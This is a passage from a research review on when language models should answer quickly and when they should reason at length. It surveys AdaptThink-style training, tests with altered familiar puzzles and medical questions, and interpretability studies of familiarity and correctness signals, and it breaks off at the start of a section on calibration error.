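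Reading the fast answer raised accuracy on the harder problems from 35.60% to 36.88%, while choosing by lowest confidence slightly reduced it. On GSM8K, choosing by confidence was slightly more accurate than the controller (61.04% against 60.96%) but used more tokens.

### Training a model to choose for itself

A model can also learn to make the choice itself, as in Claude's adaptive thinking. In *AdaptThink*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a simple version in which the model chooses with its first token. If that token is the marker that closes the reasoning section, the model answers directly; otherwise it reasons first.

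They started from an observation about a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model on 500 competition problems, sorted into five levels of difficulty. Without reasoning, the model was about as accurate as with it on the three easiest levels, and slightly more accurate on the easiest. They therefore wanted the model to skip reasoning as often as possible, provided that its accuracy stayed at least as high as before. They turned this goal into a score for each response during training:

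score = δ × (1 if the response skips reasoning, otherwise 0) + (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) − the original model's success rate on the problem

The last term comes from running the original model several times on each problem before training. Training makes responses with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. On average, training favors skipping reasoning only when the success rate without reasoning, plus δ, exceeds both the success rate with reasoning and the original model's success rate.

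Suppose δ, the bonus for skipping reasoning, is 0.05. On an easy problem, the model is right 92% of the time without reasoning and 95% with it, and the original model was right 94% of the time. Skipping reasoning then scores 0.05 + 0.92 − 0.94 = 0.03 on average, and reasoning scores 0.95 − 0.94 = 0.01, so the model learns to skip. On a harder problem, the model is right 40% of the time without reasoning and 70% with it, and the original model was right 68% of the time. Skipping then scores −0.23 on average and reasoning scores 0.02, so the model learns to reason.

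This is the decision rule from earlier, with δ in place of c/V. Here δ is how much accuracy the designer will give up on a problem to avoid reasoning about it. Turning the accuracy requirement into a penalty with weight λ gives δ = 1/λ, so a designer who cares more about accuracy uses a smaller δ. The requirement is soft, since training can accept an accuracy loss of up to δ on any problem. The value of δ is also the same for every problem, whether the reasoning would take 500 tokens or 10,000.

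The original model always reasons, so at the start of training it would never produce a response that skips reasoning, and there would be none to reward. Zhang and colleagues fix this by forcing the first token. In half of the practice responses it is the closing marker, and in the other half it is a word that usually begins reasoning, such as "Alright". They then correct the training step for the difference between these forced proportions and the model's own. Because both kinds of response keep appearing, the model can also return to a path it had begun to abandon.

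The models were trained on 40,000 mathematics problems. The results below compare a model with 1.5 billion parameters after this training with the same model before it, when it always reasoned.

| Test | Accuracy before | Change in accuracy | Average tokens before | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 79.0% | +4.1 points | 978 | −50.9% |
| MATH500 (high-school competitions) | 80.6% | +1.4 points | 4,887 | −63.5% |
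| AIME 2024 (30 olympiad-level problems) | 29.4% | +1.6 points | 12,073 | −44.7% |

Forcing the original model to skip reasoning on every problem made its responses 80% shorter but lowered its accuracy by 12.7 points on average. AdaptThink kept much of that reduction in length without losing accuracy. Some of its accuracy gains may come from better answers without reasoning, not just from choosing well when to reason, because the training rewards right answers on both paths.

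Accuracy gains also depend on the baseline. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, always reasoning and without AdaptThink's training, scored 85.7% on GSM8K, higher than AdaptThink's 83.1% after training. The difference may come from the instructions in the prompt, and it is as large as most of the gains that these papers report. The token savings are too large for this kind of noise to explain.

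*Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes two other methods. One scores responses both within each mode and between the two modes, and the other adjusts the penalty for reasoning during training. In *Thinker*, Chung, Du and Fu (2025) train a model to answer within a strict limit, evaluate that answer, refine it with more deliberation, and then summarize the result.

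Thinker raised the average accuracy of one 1.5-billion-parameter model from 25.6% to 27.3%, and of another, already trained to reason, from 45.9% to 51.0%. In the first model, the fast stage alone reached 25.2% with fewer than 1,000 tokens, making it nearly as accurate as all four stages together.

### Choosing before any reasoning

A system can also start reasoning and stop once it has reasoned enough, which researchers call early exit. Tan and colleagues argue that choosing a path at the outset is a harder version of the same problem. An early-exit method pauses after each reasoning step and estimates whether the model could already answer correctly, using what the model has written about the question so far. A method that chooses at the outset has only the question and a reasoning section that is either empty or filled with ready-made text, such as a statement that the thinking is finished.

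Tan and colleagues took six early-exit methods and applied each one before any reasoning, to decide whether the question needed it. Three use text, for example by asking the model to rate its own confidence. The other three use the model's internal numbers. One of these, DEER, has the model give a trial answer and averages the probabilities of its tokens. Another trains a small classifier on the model's internal state to predict whether the answer is right. Tan and colleagues also tried asking the model directly whether the question needed reasoning.

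The text-based methods did poorly. One uses a separate model to classify the reasoning so far as sufficient or insufficient. It never classified empty reasoning as sufficient, so it saved no tokens. With the seven-billion-parameter model, the method based on a confidence rating skipped reasoning on 54.5% of GPQA questions and halved token use, but accuracy fell from 47.5% to 29.3%.

The methods that use internal numbers were about as accurate as always reasoning, but they often saved few tokens. With the same model, DEER's accuracy stayed within half a point of always reasoning on all four tests, while it saved between 2% and 13% of the tokens. A measure based on entropy did better on GPQA, where it saved 21% of the tokens and scored 48.0%. Tan and colleagues picked the best threshold for each of these methods after seeing the results, so a router that had to set its threshold beforehand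 would probably do worse. Some of the larger gains are also fragile because they come from very few problems. AIME 2025 has at most 30 problems, so a rise of 6.7 points there means one or two more correct answers.

No method was best across all models and tests. With the smallest model, every method beat choosing at random. With the seven-billion-parameter model, the gap narrowed, and even the best method sometimes did worse than random. With the 32-billion-parameter model, leaving the reasoning section empty no longer shortened responses, so a router couldn't save tokens by choosing that path. On AIME 2025, this model wrote more tokens without its reasoning section (13,933) than with it (11,155), probably because it started reasoning again inside its answer.

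Tan and colleagues' main results cover only decisions made before reasoning, so the claim that early exit is easier rests on the argument about information and on how poorly these methods did. Lu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from routers that choose between models, which also see only the question. AdaptThink shows that deciding from the question alone can work, since its model does so and cuts the length of its responses by about half. But that model learned from tens of thousands of problems on which both paths had been tried, while most of the methods Tan and colleagues tested had no such training.

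### Which designs use familiarity

The designs that use familiarity directly are mostly older, and they handle narrow tasks in which similar problems recur. SOFAI counts past moves or compares new problems with stored ones, and Adaptive Retrieval counts page views. The newer routers for language models predict difficulty or rely on confidence. Nearest-neighbor routing falls between these two groups because it uses similarity to predict difficulty. The table leaves out Adaptive Retrieval and designs with only partial results. Its figures come from different tasks, models and baselines, so they can't be used to rank the designs.

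| Design | Signal | What it measures | Baseline | Accuracy against baseline | Compute against baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOFAI, navigation | Past moves from the same cell | Familiarity | Slow solver alone | Similar route quality | Much less time |
| SOFAI, coin planning | Similarity to stored problems | Familiarity | Slow planner alone | 222 solved against 149, counting half-met goals | 66% less time |
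| SOFAI, graph coloring | Check of the proposed coloring | Correctness | Exact search alone | 39% against 3% at 20 points, with unproved claims counted | About 20% less time |
| Nearest-neighbor routing | Models' records on similar questions | Difficulty, through similarity | Perfect router | 10 to 30 points lower | Price ignored in the main test |
| CP-Router | Number of plausible options | Confidence | Always reasoning | 1.9 points lower to 1.8 higher | 6–23% fewer tokens |
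| He and Feng's controller | Question, fast answer and its probabilities | Expected gain from reasoning | Always fast | 1.0 point higher | About 100 times more tokens |
| AdaptThink, 1.5 billion parameters | Learned choice of first token | Difficulty | Always reasoning | 1.4 to 4.1 points higher | 45–64% fewer tokens |
| DEER before reasoning, 7 billion parameters | Probabilities of a trial answer | Confidence | Always reasoning | 0.5 points lower to 0.3 higher | 2–13% fewer tokens |

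## Tests with familiar problems that have been altered

The router tests in the last section mostly used ordinary benchmark problems, so they don't show what happens when a problem only looks familiar. Researchers study this by changing a condition in a well-known problem so that the remembered answer is wrong, as in the altered bat-and-ball puzzle, and comparing scores on the two versions. Language models usually score much lower on the altered versions, and longer reasoning closes the gap only partly, if at all.

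### How the tests work

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, used a puzzle about an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colors meet, both turn the third color. The chameleons can never all become the same color, and proving this takes some thought. Malek and colleagues then changed the number of purple chameleons from 13 to 15, so that each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one and all the chameleons end up maroon.

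They made easy versions of 97 well-known puzzles in this way. All ten models they tested scored 13 to 62 percentage points lower on the easy versions. Extra difficulty can't explain the drop, at least for a solver that works from the puzzle's actual wording.

Malek and colleagues also rewrote 64 of the altered puzzles with a new setting but the same logic, for example by turning the chameleons into fans of rival football teams. The rewritten puzzles are about as difficult but much less familiar. All nine models in this comparison did better on them than on the altered ones, by 5 to 19 points, so part of the drop came from the altered puzzles' resemblance to the originals. Scores on the rewritten puzzles sometimes stayed below those on the originals. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on the originals, 50% on the altered versions and 59% on the rewritten ones.

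Researchers can also disguise a problem without changing its answer. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains that a model that relies on memory should keep its old answer when an edit changes the problem's meaning, and may fail when a paraphrase preserves the meaning. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested both kinds of change on famous probability paradoxes. Models were almost perfect on nearly all the originals, but their scores fell by over 20% on average on disguised versions. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a game-show contestant does better by switching doors. Several models still recommended switching in an altered version that reversed the correct answer.

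*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) gave models familiar tasks with changed rules, such as arithmetic in an unusual number base. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) changed the numbers in grade-school word problems and added irrelevant statements, which lowered the scores of common models. Both tested models that are now several generations old.

### What a drop shows

A larger drop on altered problems than on equally easy unfamiliar ones shows that a model relied on resemblance, though it may still have reasoned. On the altered chameleon puzzle, o1 correctly answered yes, but it adapted the long argument for the original and never mentioned the simple pairing. *ReverseMath* (2026), which rewrites mathematics problems to ask for a different quantity, describes a model that correctly worked out an answer of −1, then changed it to 20, the answer to the original problem, on the grounds that a number of feet can't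 be negative.

A drop in performance on altered problems also doesn't prove that the originals were in the training data. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026), which alters puzzles from a linguistics competition, points out that an answer that contradicts the altered text could come from a memorized solution or from patterns the model learned from widely used languages. Checking whether a model can recite the original gives more direct evidence of memorization. *ReverseMath* provides weaker evidence, finding that models repeated the original answer less often on newer benchmarks, whose problems have had less time to spread.

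### Too little reasoning on some questions, too much on others

Most of these tests only score answers. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, also looked at how models reasoned, which makes their study the most relevant to routing. They tested small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, trained on the written answers of two larger ones: DeepSeek-V3, which usually works straight through a problem, and DeepSeek-R1, which stops to check its steps and tries alternatives. The small models could therefore reason in a short style or a long one.

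The first word of a model's reasoning largely determined its style. When Nguyen and colleagues forced a model to begin with "Okay" or "Alright", it usually checked its work at length, while "To" led to shorter, more direct reasoning. Across four sets of mathematics problems, the first word changed accuracy by up to 20% and the length of the reasoning by a factor of up to 5.8.

They then compared two kinds of question. The first was addition in base 7, which uses only the digits 0 to 6. In base 7, 66 + 50 = 146, but an 8-billion-parameter model answered 116, which is the answer in ordinary base 10. It worked out the right digit, 4, and the right carry, 1, but combined them wrongly. When its response began with "Okay", the model converted both numbers to base 10 and back, added them again in base 7, and got 146.

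The second kind asked for the capitals of countries. A 1.5-billion-parameter model immediately named Athens as the capital of Greece when the first word of its response was "The". When the first word was "Okay", it went back and forth between Athens and Thessaloniki for several paragraphs and chose Thessaloniki.

By default, the models mostly used the short style on the base-7 sums and the long style on the capitals, and both choices lowered accuracy. Forcing more checking on the sums raised scores by up to 60%, though Nguyen and colleagues don't say whether this means percentage points or a relative increase.

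Misjudged familiarity could explain why the models think too little about base-7 sums, which look like ordinary school sums. But it can't explain why they overthink questions about capitals, which are familiar and can be answered from memory. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the models' choice of reasoning style depends on irrelevant features of the wording. Their test doesn't show how much familiarity contributes, because it doesn't include the same sums in base 10. Starting with "Okay" also helped on ordinary mathematics benchmarks, so the gain isn't specific to problems with changed rules.

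They attribute this to training examples that show which style someone used but not why. To test this, they trained two even smaller models on chains of equations. Each problem had two chains starting from the same value, and only one led to the variable in the question. The worked solutions always began on the right chain without giving a reason. With training, the models became very confident in their first step, even when it was wrong. Just reordering the equations could change which chain they chose.

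Longer training also reduced what Nguyen and colleagues call coverage, the chance that at least one of several attempts is right, although single attempts kept improving. Coverage stayed high when each solution began with a sentence explaining the choice of chain. In a separate experiment on school mathematics, coverage held up better when the models saw each problem solved both in words and in code instead of in only one way. A router trained on examples of which path to take could have the same weakness if the examples don't show why that path was better.

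### Altered school problems

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, built a Chinese-language benchmark called RoR-Bench from puzzles and homework problems, mostly at elementary-school level. In one problem, two cars start 300 km apart and drive toward each other at 60 and 70 km/h, so they meet after about 2.3 hours. In the altered version, they drive away from each other and never meet. Yan and colleagues required each altered problem to need a different method. They excluded changes that only replaced numbers because models handle those well.

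The benchmark has 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs with images. Each model answered every problem five times, and GPT-4o graded the answers. On the text problems, scores fell by 52 points on average. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 86.5% to 22.7%, and o1 from 86.1% to 29.9%. On the image problems, scores fell by 35 points on average.

Some altered problems, including 32 of the text problems, have no solution. Many models, including DeepSeek-R1, recognized fewer than 10% of these as unsolvable. A student might also assume that a homework problem has an answer, and Yan and colleagues give no human scores for comparison.

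### Altered medical questions

A patient can differ from the textbook case in a single important detail. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 5,383 pairs of patient descriptions that are nearly identical but differ in the details that distinguish one disease from another. GPT-5 diagnosed 54% of the original cases correctly. On the altered versions of those cases, it kept the old diagnosis 52% of the time, switched to the correct new one 29% of the time, and gave some other diagnosis the rest of the time. In more than a third of its errors, GPT-5 ignored the key detail.

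Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 multiple-choice questions from a standard medical benchmark and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked each question, and the test used the 68 for which the new option was correct. Six models, instructed to reason step by step, answered both the original and altered versions.

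All six models lost accuracy, by 8.8 to 38.2 points. DeepSeek-R1 had the smallest drop, from 92.6% to 83.8%, and Llama-3.3-70B had the largest, from 80.9% to 42.6%. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least. The test had only 68 questions, so DeepSeek-R1's drop amounts to six more wrong answers, and the true drop could plausibly be from about 3 to 19 points.

This change also makes the questions harder, because choosing "none" means ruling out every other option. Some of the drop may therefore come from this added difficulty rather than the loss of a familiar answer. Bedi and colleagues didn't give the questions to doctors, who might have lost points too.

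In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) tested doctors and language models on 100 new questions that suggest a familiar answer and then rule it out. One patient takes blood thinners, which suggests a bleed in the brain, but has no brain. Five physicians averaged 66%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%. The questions have no original versions, so the study can't measure how much altering a familiar problem lowers scores, but the models did worse than the doctors when the familiar answer was wrong.

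### Riddles without the trick

Newer models make the same kind of mistake. For *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles and removed the trick from each. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days, and rides out on Friday, which is possible because his horse is called Friday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which needs no trick.

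Nine models answered each question ten times. They averaged 84.9% on the riddles and 50.7% on the altered versions. In 90.8% of their errors on the altered versions, they looked for a trick that wasn't there. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 98% to 35%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 96% to 86%.

To check for memorization, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of the words of each original riddle and asked for the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. But memorizing the original doesn't always mislead a model, since Gemini had memorized as many riddles as Opus and its accuracy dropped only slightly on the altered versions.

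### Whether reasoning closes the gap

Reasoning models often do better than others on altered problems. In Malek and colleagues' main test, they lost 13 to 31 points, while the other models lost 29 to 62. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, wrote 149 variations on 25 classic puzzles. On these, o3 scored 59.7% and GPT-4o 29.5%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 58.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 48.3%. But these comparisons are between different models, and the stronger ones may do better because of something other than reasoning.

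The fairest comparison uses one model with reasoning on and off, or two closely related models. These are the nearest matches, with scores in percent and drops in points:

| Test | Model | Original | Altered | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoR-Bench, text | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off | 77.3 | 26.8 | 50.5 |
| RoR-Bench, text | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning on | 80.0 | 25.1 | 55.0 |
| RoR-Bench, text | Gemini 2.0 Flash, reasoning off | 73.7 | 21.4 | 52.3 |
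| RoR-Bench, text | Gemini 2.0 Flash, reasoning on | 81.9 | 23.8 | 58.1 |
| RoR-Bench, text | DeepSeek-V3 | 71.9 | 18.7 | 53.2 |
| RoR-Bench, text | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 86.5 | 22.7 | 63.8 |
| Malek and colleagues' 64 puzzles | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67 | 53 | 14 |
| Malek and colleagues' 64 puzzles | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 66 | 36 | 30 |

On RoR-Bench, reasoning improved scores on the original problems but changed scores on the altered ones by less than four points, so the gap between the two grew. On Malek and colleagues' puzzles, the reasoning version of Gemini did much worse on the altered problems. In Kim and colleagues' medical test, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 scored almost the same, at 52% and 50%.

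All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Fascendini and colleagues tested newer ones but report that none used its reasoning mode, so their results can't show whether reasoning would have helped.

If reasoning is also unreliable on altered problems, a router gains less by detecting them. In the earlier example of a familiarity router, the slow path was assumed to be right on 90% of altered problems, so the router should stop using the fast path for familiar problems once about 18% of them are altered. o1 and DeepSeek-R1 each solved about 60% of Malek and colleagues' full set of altered puzzles. If the slow path is right on 60% of altered problems, the threshold rises from 18% to about 27%.

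### Whether the altered problems are fair

A model that gives the usual answer to an altered problem may be making a reasonable guess, because people misquote famous puzzles and a reader could take a small difference for a typing error. Fascendini and colleagues consider a related argument, that looking for a trick is sensible when nearly everything written like a riddle has one. They reply that the models still fail to check whether the particular question needs a trick.

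Yan and colleagues tested the typing-error explanation by telling the models that the problems contained no mistakes and that they should follow the literal wording. Scores on the altered text problems rose by only about five points on average, so most of the drop remained, though some models gained more, such as o1, which rose from 29.9% to 41.0%. The instruction could also make models too strict about wording. For example, some declined to say whether a game was fair without a definition of fairness, and Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems fell from 81.9% to 44.4%.

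Some altered problems have more than one reasonable answer. In a puzzle from Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, a dog crosses a river without using the bridge or getting its fur wet. The usual explanation is that the river is frozen, but the altered version adds that the day is hot, so the only explanation left seems to be that the dog has no fur. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues rewrote 43 open-ended variations to narrow the possible answers, and this one became a choice between a frozen river and a bald dog. Fascendini and colleagues instead accepted any answer that logically resolved the question. All nine models scored significantly lower on the altered versions under this scoring, and all nine also scored lower under a stricter method that accepted only one answer.

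Experts can also check whether the altered questions are sound. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 of the *MedEinst* pairs and found 96.1% of them valid. Kim and colleagues examined the 20 questions that most of their physicians missed. DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on nine and consistently wrong on eight, and Kim and colleagues argue that ambiguous questions would have produced less consistent answers. A wrong answer key could also make a model look consistently wrong, but they inspected the questions that both the physicians and DeepSeek-R1 missed and found no systematic flaws.

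The best evidence on whether these tests are fair is how people do on the same items. Fascendini and colleagues gave 100 adults three riddles and three altered riddles each, with no time limit. The participants scored 50.5% on the riddles and 80.5% on the altered versions, the reverse of the models' pattern, so most of the altered riddles have a clear answer as written. The comparison isn't quite equal, because the study excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, while the models had memorized many of them. The altered versions might also mislead people who knew the originals well, as the retrieve-or-calculate experiments suggest.

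## Familiarity signals inside language models

Models' answers to altered problems show that they rely on resemblance to familiar problems. Researchers have also found signals of familiarity in the internal activity of several models as they process questions. By changing these signals, researchers can make a model decline questions it could answer or invent facts about people who don't exist. It is less clear how much the signals affect a model's answers when nobody changes them.

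### How researchers find and test a feature

For each token, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, which every layer of the network updates. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 numbers. A feature is a direction in this space, meaning a pattern across the numbers that grows stronger when some concept is present. To find features, researchers often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each list as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. They then look for a pattern that is active on text about the concept and inactive elsewhere. To test it, they change the activations while the model runs:

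new activations = old activations + α × feature direction

A positive α turns the feature up and a negative α turns it down. Researchers can also switch it off by removing its direction from the network's weights. If the answers change as expected for that concept, the feature can influence behavior.

### Known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 models to complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest. They then picked the features whose activations on the last token of each name best separated known from unknown names across all four categories.

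In the 2B model, one feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, and another on the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and the made-up *20 Angry Men*. A small change to a name is enough to switch which feature is active, so this check is finer than comparing overall wording. It probably wouldn't catch the altered bat-and-ball puzzle, which contains no such names. A name counts as "known" here if the model can recall facts about it, which is close to familiarity but not the same as the name appearing often in the training data.

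Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, which has only learned to predict text, and tested them in the chat version, which sometimes declines to answer. On 100 questions about unknown names, turning up the unknown-name feature made the 2B model decline almost every time. Removing that feature's direction from the weights made refusals much rarer. Turning up the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly, and in one example the model invented details about a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

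The unknown-name feature also interferes with recall. Later parts of the network fetch facts about a name by reading from its last token, and they read less from that token when the feature is turned up, even for a famous name.

### Declining by default

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a fuller sequence of steps in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced part of the network with 30 million features that are easier to interpret, traced which features influenced which others on a given question, and checked the result by changing those features in the real model.

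Suppose a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, and the model doesn't know the name. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, so the model declines by default. The name activates "unknown name" features, which reinforce that default. The word "sport" leads to features that favor naming a sport, but these are outweighed, and the model apologizes. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features, and the model answers "Basketball". When Lindsey and colleagues turned up the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport. When they turned them down on the Jordan question, it sometimes gave uncertain replies such as "Hypothetical".

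Recognition can override the model's default of declining even when the model lacks the fact. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. It declined when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors. For Karpathy, several known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and turning them down far enough made the model decline. The Karpathy error resembles people's false feeling of knowing the answer to a familiar question. It also shows that familiarity with a name can be high while p_f, the chance of a right fast answer, is low.

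This circuit works more like Chow's reject option than a router, because the model's alternative to answering is to decline, not to reason. The account is also incomplete. Turning up the unknown-name features didn't make the model decline the Jordan question, and the changes that did work were large compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published cases from those successes.

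### Whether models use the signal

A large enough push might change behavior through pathways the model doesn't normally use. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this on Ferrando and colleagues' features. They first reproduced the original effect. On 400 questions about unknown names, a strong push on the unknown-name feature raised refusals from 33% to 79%. They then set the feature to a value near the top of its natural range, at the name's last token only, and refusals rose by 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. A value higher than any the model produced on its own raised refusals by 12 points.

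The known-name feature did no better. People can ask about the same video game as "Battlefield Play4Free" or "BFP4F", and the model's accuracy on such questions was 11.2 points higher when they used the common name. Copying all the activations at that point from the common-name question into the rare-name one recovered almost the whole gain, but copying only the known-name feature recovered none of it, so this feature doesn't explain the gain.

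A single feature may be too narrow a target. Che and Li also tested a broader direction, the average difference between activations on known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying its value from an unknown-name question into a known-name one reproduced 89% of the natural difference in refusals, but the reverse swap removed only 7%. The signal was nearly enough to cause refusals, but the model hardly depended on it at that point in the network, perhaps because other parts carry the same information. In Gemma 2 2B the pattern was reversed, with the first swap reproducing 27% of the difference and the second removing 61%.

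In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found that Gemma 2 2B's activations perfectly separated real from invented things, but the direction that separated them was about 83 degrees from the direction that produces refusals. Steering the model along the first direction reduced invented answers only from about 70% to 40%. When the researchers tilted that direction 15 degrees toward the refusal direction, the model declined 73% of questions with obviously invented names, 60% of those with plausible invented names, and only 1.8% of questions about real things.

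### Newer models

In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) tested twelve models from four families, including Gemma-4 and Qwen3, on 1,200 real Polish people and cities and 240 invented ones. Brzezinka used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, at the end of the question, before the model answered. In the largest model of each family, the probe distinguished real from invented names with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random real name above a random invented one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier that saw only the spelling reached 0.79, so some of the probes' success may come from how the names look.

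The signal also rose with Wikipedia page views, which Adaptive Retrieval uses to measure familiarity, but mainly in models with extra training on Polish. The correlation was 0.57 in the Polish model Bielik-11B and 0.09 in Gemma-4-12B. Popularity is therefore a poor measure of what a particular model has learned.

Only Gemma-4 declined to answer. In its 12-billion-parameter version, steering toward "unfamiliar" raised refusals about well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering toward "familiar" lowered refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model made up fluent biographies instead. Each group had only 42 names, and the steering acted on every token, so the experiment shows that the direction can change refusals but not whether the model normally relies on it.

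The other three families never declined in 1,600 answers each. Qwen3-14B was usually right about only seven of the 240 real people and cities in its test. It still always gave an answer, even though its activations separated real names from invented ones (AUROC 0.86). Gemma-4 declined more than half the questions about real people but only 3% of those about cities. A model may therefore have a readable familiarity signal, but its training may determine whether that signal has any effect.

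### Predicting a right answer before it exists

A router needs to predict whether the fast answer will be right, and recognizing the subject of a question is only part of that. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) built a probe for correctness. They had six open models answer trivia questions and recorded the activations at the end of each question. They then subtracted the average activations for questions the model went on to get wrong from the average for those it got right, which gave a "correctness direction". A new question scores higher the further its activations lie along this direction.

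They compared this probe with a classifier that saw only the question's text and with the model's own stated confidence. All the training was on trivia. These are AUROC values averaged over the six models:

| Test questions | Probe | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
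| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The text classifier was slightly better on trivia but transferred poorly to new subjects, so the activations hold information about the model's abilities that the wording alone doesn't. Questions that drew an "I don't know" scored lowest, which suggests the direction works as a confidence signal. On GSM8K, however, the trivia probe was little better than guessing. It may partly detect whether the model can recall a fact, and word problems require more than recall. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) likewise concludes that internal states mainly reflect recall of knowledge rather than truthfulness.

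A probe trained on mathematics problems can predict whether a model will solve such problems. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether the most common of a model's five answers to each problem was correct. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, the probes' AUROC fell from 0.78 at low reasoning effort to 0.70 at medium and 0.64 at high, while the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. A more flexible probe reached 0.76 at high effort, recovering much of the loss. The simple probes thus estimated the chance of success with fast reasoning (p_f) better than with slow reasoning (p_s), though the decision rule needs both.

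Lugoloobi and colleagues also built a router that gives each model its own probe and picks the model with the highest predicted success minus a penalty for cost. On a set of competition problems, it matched the best model's 92% accuracy at about 70% lower cost. On GSM8K, it chose a small mathematics model that did as well as the strongest model (94.5% against 94.4%) at about a seventh of the cost. They didn't test whether a probe trained on mathematics works on code.

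Reading such a signal is easier than using it to control the model. In *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026), switching off 300 features linked to correctness individually changed the model's calibration error by only about 0.01 percentage points on average.

### Two paths in a single pass

A model may sometimes use a rough method and an exact one together. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59 along two paths at once. One path estimates the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits, with a feature for "6 plus 9" leading to one for sums ending in 5. Combining the two paths gives 95.

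The last-digit feature works like an entry in a memorized addition table. It was also active outside arithmetic questions, for instance when the model had to work out a journal's publication year from its volume number. A sum can therefore be new as a whole but have familiar parts, which is one way a fast path can succeed on new problems. When asked how it got 95, the model described the standard method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. A model's account of its own method may be a poor guide to which path it used.

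Both paths run in the same pass through the network and their results combine, so no router chooses between them. This is harder to extend to written reasoning, where running both paths means generating every extra token.

### From recognizing a name to deciding to reason

These experiments measured whether a model declines to answer or whether its answer is correct. None changed a familiarity signal to see whether the model reasoned more. Claude 3.5 Haiku came out before Anthropic introduced slow reasoning, and Brzezinka ran Qwen3 with reasoning switched off.

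The closest evidence concerns the length of reasoning. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that, across several thousand competition problems, GPT-OSS-20B wrote more on those that students had found harder. They conclude that its reasoning follows human difficulty rather than its own chance of failure. But the model also wrote more on problems it was more likely to get wrong, so the data don't cleanly separate the two explanations. The data also don't show how familiar the model was with any of the problems.

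A direct test would use a model that chooses when to reason, as AdaptThink trains models to do. Researchers could copy the familiarity signal from a question the model knows well into one it doesn't, keep the value within its natural range, and count how often the model then skips reasoning.

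## How confidence signals go wrong

A router that relies on a confidence signal can misroute problems when the signal is wrong. Researchers usually check such a signal by averaging over thousands of answers, and the average can look good even when the router sends a whole class of problems to the wrong reasoning mode.

### Calibration and discrimination

The most common check is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of 10 points each, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

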